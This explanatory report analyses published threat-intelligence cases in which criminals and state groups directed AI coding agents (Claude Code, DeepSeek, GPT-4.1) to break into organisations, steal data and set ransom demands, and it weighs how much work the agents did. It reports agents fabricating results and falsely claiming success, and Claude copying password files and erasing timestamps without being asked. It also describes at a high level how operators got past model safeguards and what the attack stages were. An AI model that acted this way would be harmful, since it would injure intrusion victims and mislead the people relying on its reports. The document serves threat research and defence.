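# What criminal and state misuse of AI agents shows about what the agents can do

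## What misuse cases can show, and who reports them

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or calling online services, over many steps. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and look after computer systems, and give them the passwords, files and network access they need for that work. Since 2025, AI developers and security firms have published accounts of criminals and state groups directing agents to carry out break-ins, data theft and fraud. These accounts are called threat-intelligence reports, and the person directing the agent is called the operator.

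These accounts also matter for judging agents that nobody misuses. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its payroll system for a year, and the agent never takes anything. The agent may be unwilling to steal or unable to, and the year's records would look the same either way. An agent's disposition is what it tends to do when it is able to choose, so a clean year is evidence about disposition only if the agent could have done harm. Restraint, in the strict sense, means not taking a harmful action that was open to the agent, so any formal inference from restraint must start with an estimate of ability.

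Ordinary work is a poor guide to an agent's exploitation ability, meaning what it can achieve against real systems or people if it is set on doing so. Processing payroll never requires breaking into another server, so whatever skill the agent has at that doesn't show. A misuse case reveals the skill. The operator chooses the aim, so the result doesn't depend on which aims the agent would choose itself, and observers can look at whether it succeeded. In several cases the operators first had to overcome the model's safeguards. That is some evidence about the model's disposition, but what the agent achieved afterwards is evidence about its exploitation ability.

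A successful intrusion shows that the model could do it with the tools and human help it had. A failed intrusion is much weaker evidence that the model lacked the ability, because the cause may be a refusal, a well-defended target or a careless operator. Successes also show only the minimum that agents can do, since the strongest models may be missing from the record. The cyber cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) all involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models.

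Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) had to separate intent from ability when they scored accounts banned by Anthropic in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. The traditional formula for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any factor makes the score zero. They instead added three components: the human's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user experiments with a coding agent and unintentionally produces a working attack tool. Multiplication would give this case a score of zero, even though the model had demonstrated considerable ability. The intent in their score is the human's, but an agent's own will also needs to be judged separately from its ability.

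### The agent and its harness

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and task instructions. Security writers also call this "scaffolding" or a "framework". The harness sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model outputs a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to produce its next output. This loop can repeat thousands of times. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is the most common harness in the misuse cases.

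Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a case in which the model's role is easy to distinguish from the harness's. A Chinese-speaking operator used Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Hermes Agent supplied a command line, a store of reusable procedures and a link to the messaging service Telegram, through which the operator sent orders. The model chose targets, assessed their weaknesses and wrote code. The results might have been quite different with a weaker model or a poorer harness. A misuse case therefore shows what the model and harness can do together, and further evidence is needed to tell how much of the result is due to the model.

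### The stages of an intrusion

In a hypothetical example of the stages, an operator uses an agent to target a chain of garden centres that has an online shop.

- **Reconnaissance.** The agent lists the company's websites and finds a forgotten booking page that runs on out-of-date software.
- **First access.** It gets into the server behind that page, through a flaw in the software or with a password that somebody leaked years ago.
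- **Movement to further systems.** On the booking server it finds a saved login for the customer database, and the login works.
- **Collection of data.** It searches the database and picks out names, addresses and payment details from among the stock lists.
- **Removal of data.** It copies the selected files to a machine that the operator controls.

The operator may then sell the data or demand money for it. Real intrusions skip stages, repeat them or begin in the middle, for instance with a login the operator bought. The operator can also build in approval points, where the agent waits for a human decision. A cautious operator might put the first just before the agent enters the booking server.

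Security researchers often work with a finer division, the ATT&CK catalogue of the American non-profit organisation MITRE, which sorts attackers' techniques under 14 tactics.

### Knowing, doing, and doing it with little help

A misuse case can support three different claims: that the model knows how an attack works, that the agent can carry one out against a real system, and that it can do so with little human help. A question-and-answer test on network security is enough to support the first claim. But on a real system, an unusual server setting may defeat a textbook attack, or a saved login may have expired, and the agent has to notice this and try something else. It also has to report truthfully what happened, which a written test of hacking knowledge would not measure. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an account of a group that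 Anthropic labels GTG-1002, reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained logins that did not work.

Much of the known misuse is preparation, so it provides little evidence of what an agent can do inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because investigators had enough detail to match the activity to the ATT&CK catalogue. Of these, 560 had used Claude to help develop malware, but only 54, or 6.5 percent, had used it to move between machines in a victim's network. Yet 80 percent of the accounts had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An agent's involvement in a case is therefore weak evidence that it attacked anything, since it may only have written code that a human may or may not have used later.

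It is even harder to tell how much the human did. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques from the catalogue, about as many as dozens of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk, yet they gave it their maximum score of 100. They attribute the difference to how the agent chained the stages together and made decisions along the way, which a count of techniques does not capture. To judge the human share of the work in a given case, one would want to know what the operator typed, how often the agent stopped for approval, and how much work people had already put into the harness, since that work is also human help, even when the operator's instruction is only two lines long.

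### Four vantage points

Which of these facts come out depends on where the investigator stood. The known cases come from four places.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can examine logs of the requests it receives and the outputs it returns. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic's investigators could tell that no human was typing each step because the requests came so fast, at times several operations per second. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's internal label for an actor it has observed abusing AI. Anthropic acknowledged that it can see only the use of Claude. It therefore can't see work that an operator gives to another company's model, or much of what happens to stolen data later.

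Outsiders have trouble checking such a report. The one on GTG-1002 contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could use to look for the same attacker. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) gives this as the reason independent researchers disputed the account. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's openness but asked, in Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, how the company had learned of the attack and how it had identified the group as Chinese-backed. The campaign's entry in the ATT&CK catalogue adds little independent confirmation, because MITRE's descriptions of the techniques follow Anthropic's account closely and nearly all cite the same reference. Anthropic's September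 2026 report does list indicators of compromise for several of its cases.

**Files from attackers' servers.** Investigators sometimes obtain files that operators or their agents have exposed by mistake. In the DeepSeek case, the agent, acting on a Telegram command, started a file server in the operator's home directory, which exposed the whole workspace to the internet. Unit 42 could then examine the harness's settings, the target lists and the logs of the agent's sessions. In June 2026, researchers at the security firm Hunt.io found another open directory. According to *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Paganini, 2026), it held 2,431 files, including victims' source code and notes in Chinese.

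This is probably the best position from which to judge the division of labour between operator and agent, because the operator's instructions and the agent's commands can appear together, whichever company made the model. But anything the operator deleted or never saved is missing. Unit 42 found signs that the operator it was investigating had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in directories for developing attacks, but it found no chat logs, so it could not verify what Codex had done there. It also found traces of attacks on a list of machines that the operator had since deleted.

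An exposed control panel provides evidence similar to a recovered file. In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found hackers using about two dozen openly accessible copies of Cairn, an open-source platform for coordinating agents, and he could watch the work live. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* describes what he saw. In his main case, he still had to infer which models were used from the name of a software component, as iXBT's *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) explains. If a panel contains an agent's own report of success, someone still has to check whether the report is true.

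Researchers can put a deliberately vulnerable machine online as a decoy and record whoever attacks it. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* does this and adds techniques for detecting AI agents. One technique is to plant ordinary text that a simple scanning program would ignore but a language model might act on. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reported that an attacker responded to planted text in this way. Clark, who works for the security company Sysdig, named the attacker. He never calls the first machine in the case a decoy, but the planted text and his mention of a "jail" that captured the attacker's files suggest that it was one.

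A decoy records the agent's actions in fine detail, with exact times, but almost nothing about the human operator. The ransom note that JADEPUFFER left named a Bitcoin address that belongs to a live wallet but also appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation. The model may have reproduced the address from its training data, or the operator may have entered it on purpose. Clark could not tell which because he could not see the agent's instructions or settings. For the same reason, it is unclear how much of the plan came from the operator. A break-in at a decoy is also weak evidence of how the agent would fare against a well-defended machine, because the researchers made the decoy easy to enter.

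**Victims and public authorities.** The organisation that suffered an intrusion is best placed to say what it lost, but badly placed to say whether an agent was responsible. Check Point Research observed that commands from an AI agent look much like those of a skilled human, and that every operation in its digest was discovered through attackers' mistakes or monitoring by AI providers, none through the victims' own controls. Victims may also not know the extent of the damage, or may not want to discuss it. Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute both dismissed a breach that a security firm had reported in detail, according to SC Media. Of the companies that Reuters identified from the Cairn panels, the farm-equipment maker Deere saw no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information, while the engine maker Cummins was still investigating a supplier's website. Reuters could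 not establish how much data the hacker had taken. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, however, did confirm a nearly autonomous attack in July 2026, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*.

A case is better supported when evidence from two of these sources overlaps. The Israeli firm Gambit Security based its findings on the Mexican breach on material from the attacker's servers. Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* notes that after Gambit published them, Anthropic investigated the claims and banned the accounts involved. OpenAI likewise confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had already disabled an account it believed belonged to the DeepSeek operator.

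The main intrusion cases, with the evidence for each, are these:

| Case | Date | Operator | Models | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vibe hacking" campaign | Identified June 2025 | Unnamed actor | Claude, in Claude Code | Anthropic's logs |
| GTG-1002 | September 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group, by Anthropic's attribution | Claude, in Claude Code | Anthropic's logs |
| Mexican government agencies | December 2025 to February 2026 | One unidentified person | Claude, in Claude Code; OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Files from the attacker's servers; Anthropic's own inquiry |
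| GTG-50014 | Disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 | Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters | Claude | Anthropic's logs |
| GTG-20006 | Disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 | Group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage | Claude | Anthropic's logs |
| GTG-10007 | Disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 | Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha | Claude | Anthropic's logs |
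| Hermes Agent campaign | May 2026 | One Chinese-speaking person | Mainly DeepSeek | Files on an exposed server, found by Unit 42 |
| JADEPUFFER | Reported July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Captured commands, probably from a decoy, reported by Clark |
| Cairn campaign | From 25 September 2026 | One Chinese-speaking hacker | Probably DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in Claude Code | Exposed control panels; victims' statements to Reuters |

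## The two Claude Code campaigns of 2025

In 2025 Anthropic reported two campaigns in which operators used Claude Code against real organisations. A criminal ran the first, which Anthropic identified in June, to steal data and extort money. A group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state ran the second, identified in September, for espionage. In both, the operators first overcame the model's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the human operators did much less of the work in the second campaign.

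### GTG-2002: data theft and extortion

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) states that the extortion campaign, labelled GTG-2002, may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month. These included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The operator copied sensitive data and threatened to publish it, rather than encrypting victims' files and selling back the key, as criminals who demand ransoms often do.

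The agent worked at every stage of the campaign. It scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways that staff use to reach their employer's network from outside, and sorted the vulnerable ones by country and technology. Inside a network, it found the servers that manage user accounts and the database servers, and it extracted several sets of logins. It also altered a program for carrying hidden network traffic so that Windows' built-in antivirus software would not recognise it. When the first disguises failed, it produced others, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the agent noticed the failure or the operator pointed it out.

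The agent then went through the stolen files and took social security numbers, bank details, patient records and export-controlled documents from a defence contractor, a financial institution and several healthcare providers. It used the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand. The ransom notes asked for between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic says elsewhere in the report that demands were occasionally higher. Each note set a deadline of 48 to 72 hours and cited the victim's exact finances, number of employees and industry regulations. The agent also wrote what it called "profit plans", which compared blackmailing the organisation, selling its data to other criminals and blackmailing the individuals named in the files.

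Setting a ransom takes little hacking skill, but it does require reading a set of accounts and judging what the organisation can afford and what it fears. Companies use agents for very similar analysis every day, and an agent that does a charity's bookkeeping probably has most of this ability already. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid, so we can't tell whether the agent chose the amounts well.

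It is also hard to tell how closely the operator steered Claude Code. The operator kept a file of standing instructions that Claude Code read at the start of its work, with preferred methods of attack and rules for ranking targets. Anthropic's simulated version of this file includes a seven-step checklist for each new network, from reconnaissance to keeping a lasting foothold, which is a good deal of help. Yet Anthropic called the real file "simply a preferential guide" and credited the agent with deciding how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the demands.

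Anthropic's descriptions of how Claude and the operator divided the work in GTG-2002 don't quite match. The August report says Claude gave operational support and guidance during live intrusions, which suggests a person at the keyboard. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, telling The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, when contrasting the campaign with GTG-1002, Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" and that the operator had started from VPN access that was already compromised. All three could be true if Claude ran most of the commands while the operator directed each step. But Anthropic published no timings or session logs for GTG-2002, so the case is good evidence that an agent can do useful work at each stage but weak evidence that it can do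 so with little help. The success rate is also unknown, because Anthropic reported 17 victims but not how many organisations the operator tried to attack.

### GTG-1002: an espionage campaign in six phases

The second campaign targeted about 30 organisations in several countries: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Congress under oath that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

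Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* puts the number at four, a success rate of about 13 percent, counting only intrusions that Anthropic's investigators validated. The count may be unreliable, because it isn't in Anthropic's report and VentureBeat also attributes to the report a comparison with "10-15 skilled operators" that the report doesn't contain. Whatever the exact number, it is a minimum, because Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and may have stopped some attempts halfway. But Graham said most of the attempts failed.

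The group had built a harness around Claude Code. A central program tracked each attack's progress, moved it from one phase to the next and collected the results, while separate instances of Claude carried out tasks such as scanning or testing logins. The instances used tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software. Klein said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the harness, and that building it was the hardest part of the system.

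Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, a human entered a target and started the harness, and the agent did almost nothing.

The agent needed hardly any guidance for the next stage, reconnaissance. It listed each target's systems, studied how users logged in and looked for weaknesses. It worked on several targets at once, kept a separate record for each, and catalogued hundreds of services in total. In one of the successful intrusions, it also mapped the victim's internal network and identified the most valuable systems, including databases.

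In the third phase, the agent tested the weaknesses it had found. In Anthropic's example, the agent identified a flaw of a known type in a target's web-facing system, researched ways to exploit it, wrote code to do so, checked that the code would work and wrote a report. At this approval point, a human read the report and authorized the attack. The agent then broke in and began to explore the internal systems.

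In the fourth phase, the agent gathered logins and digital certificates from inside the network to reach further systems. It tried them on those systems and worked out which login opened which service. The humans reviewed the logins and decided whether the agent could enter particularly sensitive systems.

According to Anthropic, the agent had the most freedom in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, it searched the databases, extracted data, identified what was proprietary and sorted it by intelligence value. A human then approved the final choice of what to take.

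Anthropic counts documentation as the sixth phase, although the agent kept records throughout. These covered the services it had found, the logins, the stolen data and the progress of each attack, so the operators could resume an intrusion after an interruption or pass it to a colleague. Anthropic found signs that the group later gave other teams its lasting access.

In a shorter post about the campaign, Anthropic estimated that humans made decisions at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each attack. The agent still did some serious things between them. In one example from the full report, it used a stolen login to enter a database, created a hidden account for getting back in later, downloaded the results "to local system" and sorted them. A human reviewed the findings and approved what to remove only in the last step listed. If "local system" meant the operators' own machine, the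 data had left before anyone approved its removal. MITRE takes it to mean that the agent gathered the files in one place before removal, though its catalogue entry is based on the same report. On either reading, the agent created the hidden account before a human reviewed the work.

The approval points don't show that the agent would have been stuck without a human. The operators may have added them to limit the risk of exposure or to keep control over which victims they attacked. Or they may have added them because they couldn't trust the agent's results, and there is some evidence for that.

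### The human share of the work

Anthropic published how long the agent and the human each spent on two parts of an attack. The first part runs from scanning a target to exploring its internal systems, and the second is the database extraction. The human share of the time is the human's minutes divided by the combined minutes of the human and the agent.

| Example | Agent's time | Human's time | Human share, both at their shortest | Human share, both at their longest |
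|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scanning to break-in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 3.2 percent | 4.0 percent |
| Database extraction | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 4.0 percent | 5.3 percent |

In the first row, for instance, the shortest times give 2 ÷ (60 + 2), or 3.2 percent. Anthropic doesn't say whether the quick approvals went with the quick runs. Pairing the longest human time with the shortest agent time would make the human share 14.3 percent in both examples, and the opposite pairing would make it about 1 percent.

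Yet Anthropic attributes 10 to 20 percent of the "total effort" to the humans, and 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work to the agent. Graham's written testimony explains most of the difference. He wrote that the agent automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tasks, and that in the rest, humans reviewed its output and gave it directions. A two-minute approval and an hour-long scan each count as one task, so the humans' share of the tasks is larger than their share of the time.

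Anthropic's lists of steps allow a rough check of its estimate that the human share of the work was 10 to 20 percent. In the break-in example, Anthropic lists 14 actions by the agent and two by the human, a human share of 12.5 percent. In the database example it lists nine and two, or 18 percent. Both results fall within the estimated range, but this may be partly luck, because the length of such a list depends on how finely its author divides the work, and Anthropic has not published the count behind its estimate.

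The time figures may be more useful for judging what one person can do with an agent. Pairing the short times with each other and the long times with each other gives 18 to 30 minutes of agent work for each minute of human attention. An operator who only reviewed results could, in principle, keep at least 18 such attacks going at once. Graham's preliminary estimate was that the agent did the work of a ten-person team with one human managing it. This is a different comparison, because it concerns how many people the group would have needed without the agent.

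All of these figures leave out the work of building the harness. Suppose one engineer spent four weeks (160 hours) on it, and operators then spent half an hour on approvals for each of 30 targets. The approvals would take 15 hours, less than a tenth of the human total. The group could reuse the harness on the next 30 targets, so the engineer's share of the total human hours would shrink with every campaign. The percentage therefore describes an attack by an agent that people had already equipped with a harness. An agent that wasn't given one would have to build its own or work without it.

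The operators' working hours in the logs are another hint about how much the agent depended on people. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly operated from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to do nothing during a Chinese holiday. Graham added that the operators took lunch breaks. Anthropic treated this schedule as evidence that they were Chinese. An agent that needs a few minutes of attention every few hours could also do a lot of work overnight, but the group seems to have made little use of that. Perhaps the operators wanted to be present while it ran.

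### False successes and ordinary tools

According to Anthropic, Claude overstated its findings, reported logins that didn't work, and sometimes made up data or presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Graham said it also reported success when it had failed. The operators therefore had to check its results, which took time and reduced the benefit of using an agent.

They seem to have been aware of the problem. Klein told the Wall Street Journal what the humans typed at the approval points, and Technology Magazine (2026) reprinted his examples. Most were brief instructions to continue or stop, but one was "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" Whoever typed that knew enough to question Claude's work, and so contributed skill as well as permission.

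Anthropic describes the errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it gave no error rate, so it is unclear how large the obstacle is. Some errors would also hinder an attack less than others. The agent would find out that a login didn't work when it next tried to use it, and it did test logins in the fourth phase. But no error message would reveal that it had mislabeled a public document as secret, so that mistake might go unnoticed until a human read the file. Because the agent's own reports were unreliable, it matters that Anthropic validated the intrusions it counted, although the company did not explain how.

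The agent relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that professional security testers also use, such as network scanners, password crackers and tools for exploiting databases. The group wrote custom software mainly to connect these programs to Claude. Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. The agent contributed by choosing among known methods, adapting them to a particular system and deciding what to try next. This is somewhat worrying for an estimate of latent ability, since an agent that can run commands and install software could obtain the same programs. But downloading them is easy, and the group still put a lot of work into making them function together.

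Anthropic's report doesn't name the version of Claude involved, so the result can't be tied to a particular model, only to one available by September 2025.

### The dispute over the GTG-1002 report

Security researchers criticized the report within days of its publication. Their most common complaint was that it contained no indicators of compromise. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report", according to CyberScoop. A security consultant who goes by Kostas T called it "90% Flex 10% Value" in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. In the same article, an offensive-security specialist known as djnn complained that little of the information was verifiable and that the report named neither the tools nor the kind of data stolen. The news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details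 and got no answer, according to its article *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

As a counterexample, The Stack pointed to a report that the security firm Volexity had published five weeks earlier. That report covered another suspected Chinese group that Volexity believed was using language models, and it included indicators.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. Graham repeated under oath that the company had shared them with partners, including other AI developers. So some outsiders should have been able to look for traces of the campaign, though the public still can't. Anthropic also named no victim who could confirm the account.

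Publishing the indicators could have helped companies discover break-ins, but it wouldn't have shown whether Claude or a person had chosen each step, so it would have settled less than the critics implied. Jen Easterly, the former director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated, where the model had made things up and how often humans had intervened. She suggested that Anthropic publish prompts, code samples and failures, which would come closer to showing who had chosen each step.

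Easterly's questions bear directly on the 80 to 90 percent figure, which Anthropic said it had derived from the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, found 90 percent hard to believe. She thought the incident looked like a hybrid, with humans supervising the critical decisions. She also thought existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought many of the details were plausible but probably overstated.

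Graham answered part of this in testimony a month later, when he made clear that the percentage refers to tasks. The timing examples also support the claim that humans spent little time on each attack. But Anthropic has not published how it divided the campaign into tasks, or whether it counted the hours that operators spent checking false results. The first version of its shorter post also wrongly said that the agent made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second, but Technology Magazine was still printing the wrong figure in January 2026. The corrected rate is too fast for a person typing, but an ordinary script can match it, so speed alone can't show how much of the judgement was Claude's.

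Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, had a different reason for doubt: he refused to believe that attackers could get more out of these models than everyone else could. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), he asked why the models "give these attackers what they want 90% of the time" when other users have to put up with flattery, refusals and nonsense. But the 90 percent is the share of the work the AI did and doesn't measure how often that work succeeded. According to Anthropic, these attackers also got plenty of nonsense, and most of their attempts failed. They had also built a harness that most users don't have.

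Ars Technica asked what the benefit of removing humans was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether a more traditional operation would have done better. Nobody can say, because no comparable group of human hackers attacked the same 30 organisations. Beaumont added that the attackers weren't inventing anything new, and Anthropic agrees. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, replied in Live Science that the attacks were trivial and that the alarming part was how far the AI had organised them by itself. For measuring exploitation ability, Wilkes's argument is stronger, because an agent that gets into a government agency with well-known methods has still got in. The low success rate matters more than the lack of new methods, because it means that the agent's ability was unreliable even with this harness and these operators.

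Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the report "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does have something to gain from a frightening report, which advertises how capable its model is. Graham also used the case before Congress to argue for continued limits on exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic already favoured. But the three immediate measures he listed were government testing, the sharing of threat intelligence and better tools for defenders, none of which would have restricted open models. LeCun had an interest too, as Meta was releasing its own models openly.

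The report also contains admissions that an advertiser would probably leave out, including that attackers got past Claude's safeguards and that Claude made up results. These admissions make it less likely that the account was invented outright, though the percentage it gives could still be exaggerated.

A few commentators found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, said she would have expected them to build something in-house, where no American company could watch, and speculated that they wanted to be noticed. Graham said they chose Claude because American models were the most advanced. The attribution to China matters for assessing what the agents can do mainly because a well-funded state group can build a better harness than most criminals can.

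Later evidence supports the claim that an agent can carry out this kind of intrusion. Check Point Research noted in May 2026 that the breach of Mexican government agencies, which began about a month after Anthropic's report, had a similar architecture and left records that investigators recovered. But this evidence can't confirm how many of GTG-1002's targets were breached or how much of the work Claude did in that campaign.

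## The breach of Mexican government agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an unidentified operator used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government bodies and copy very large numbers of personal records. The victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments and Mexico City's civil registry. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered the breach and announced it in February 2026. Its researchers don't believe the operator had ties to a foreign government, according to Bloomberg's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026).

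The early accounts disagree on some basic facts. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, counted ten agencies and a financial institution, while Gambit's own publications report nine agencies. Gambit Security's February announcement, *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026), blamed "a small group of individuals", but its April technical report describes a single operator. The April report probably reflects a fuller analysis, though two people sharing a server and an account would be hard to distinguish from one.

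### The recovered record

Gambit's researchers were testing new ways to observe hackers online when they found long, publicly visible conversations between the operator and Claude. Check Point Research adds that researchers recovered material from servers the attacker controlled. Gambit delayed its technical report, *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*, until 10 April to give the victims more time to respond, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*.

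SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026) summarises that report in detail. The logs contain 1,088 prompts from the operator and 5,317 commands that the agent ran across 34 sessions. Gambit also recovered more than 400 custom attack scripts. Unlike Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, Gambit's report gives counts of prompts and commands and includes indicators of compromise. Gambit's researchers could also compare what the operator typed with what the agent did next, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's claims of success.

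The counts still come only from Gambit, but a second firm has examined part of the evidence. Dragos, which specialises in securing industrial systems, analysed 350 artifacts from the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Dragos described a similar split between the models, with Claude doing most of the technical work and GPT models analysing data.

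Investigators often have less evidence to work with. Unit 42 studied another campaign, which hit a transport organisation and federal ministries in Mexico, and inferred that the attackers had used a language model partly because they ran a numbered series of scripts, each apparently fixing the one before. The attackers also had a chat program for language models on one of their servers. This is reasonable evidence, but a person working without a model could also write a new script each time the last one failed.

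### What each model did

The operator began preparing in November 2025, about a month before the first major attacks. Before using Claude Code on a live system, the operator set up a project, wrote prompts and listed approved command patterns, presumably so that the agent wouldn't have to stop for permission each time. A count of prompts doesn't include this human preparation.

The tax authority was an early target. Claude Code scanned its systems, helped write code to exploit a flaw in a public-facing server, and kept revising the code until it ran there. At one point it edited a script eight times in seven minutes. That left little time for a person to diagnose each failure, so the agent probably did most of the diagnosis itself. Anthropic's account of GTG-2002 had left open how much of this kind of work the agent did itself.

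Inside the networks, Claude Code helped the operator gain full control of individual machines. On one server it found a badly protected file, proposed several ways to exploit it, changed a script and reset the timestamps to make the change harder to notice. It also mapped the victims' systems and set up hidden connections between them.

Some of Claude's actions went beyond what the operator had asked for. Check Point Research reports that after the operator gained full control of a civil registry server, Claude copied the server's encrypted password file and cleaned up timestamps without being prompted to do either. Both steps were consistent with reference material on attack techniques that the operator had supplied earlier. Claude therefore showed some initiative in deciding when to use a technique, but the idea may well have come from that material.

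GPT-4.1 had the narrower job of analyzing technical data from breached servers. The operator's 17,550-line program collected the data, such as the servers' settings, running software and stored logins, and sent it to the model. The model turned data from 305 of the tax authority's servers into 2,597 reports, which the operator then used to assign tasks to new Claude sessions. GPT-4.1 wasn't acting as an agent in this part of the campaign, because the program and the operator decided what to do with its output.

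It still saved the operator a lot of work. If a human analyst needed 15 minutes per report, writing all 2,597 would take about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told Bloomberg that the reports included ready-to-execute plans and named the next internal targets and the logins to use. The reports would be less useful if many of the plans were wrong, and the published summaries give no error rate.

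OpenAI said that it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its usage policies, that its tools had refused to comply, and that it had banned the accounts. This seems to conflict with the fact that someone's GPT-4.1 account produced 2,597 reports. They could both be true if the model refused openly malicious requests but processed the server data, since an ordinary system administrator might also ask for a summary of a server's settings. A model can thus contribute a good deal to an intrusion by answering requests that don't look malicious.

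### How closely the operator steered

The recovered counts allow some simple calculations that aren't possible for the earlier campaigns.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per prompt | 5,317 ÷ 1,088 | 4.9 |
| Prompts per session | 1,088 ÷ 34 | 32 |
| Commands per session | 5,317 ÷ 34 | 156 |
| Prompts per government body | 1,088 ÷ 9 | 121 |

On average, the operator typed a prompt after every five commands. Anthropic estimated four to six critical human decisions per attack in GTG-1002, and the 121 prompts per body here are 20 to 30 times that number. The comparison is rough, because a prompt may be just "continue", which involves no real decision. Even so, this operator seems to have supervised the attack much more closely than the Chinese group did.

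The averages don't show how the commands were distributed across prompts. A session in which 31 prompts led to one command each and a single prompt led to 125 would have the same averages as a session in which every prompt led to about five, but the run of 125 would be far better evidence that the agent could work alone. Gambit's logs should contain the number of commands that followed each prompt, which would settle the question. The ratio may also understate how much the agent did between prompts, because a single command can start a script that carries out hundreds of steps.

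Frequent prompting doesn't necessarily mean that the operator supplied the expertise. According to SOCRadar, some prompts asked for explanations of unfamiliar systems, and the agent supplied the technical guidance. Others asked where to go next. Simpson said the operator wanted every government identity available and asked Claude, "Where else can I find these identities?" He thought this meant that some of the hacks were opportunistic. The operator set the general aim, but the agent apparently helped choose which agencies to target, whereas in GTG-1002 humans chose the targets.

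The operator also did some of the hacking by hand, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026). Claude Code generated about 75 percent of the commands executed remotely, and the operator and other tools accounted for the rest. If all 5,317 of Claude Code's logged commands ran on victims' machines, the rest would come to roughly 1,770. It is unclear whether these were routine or included the hardest steps.

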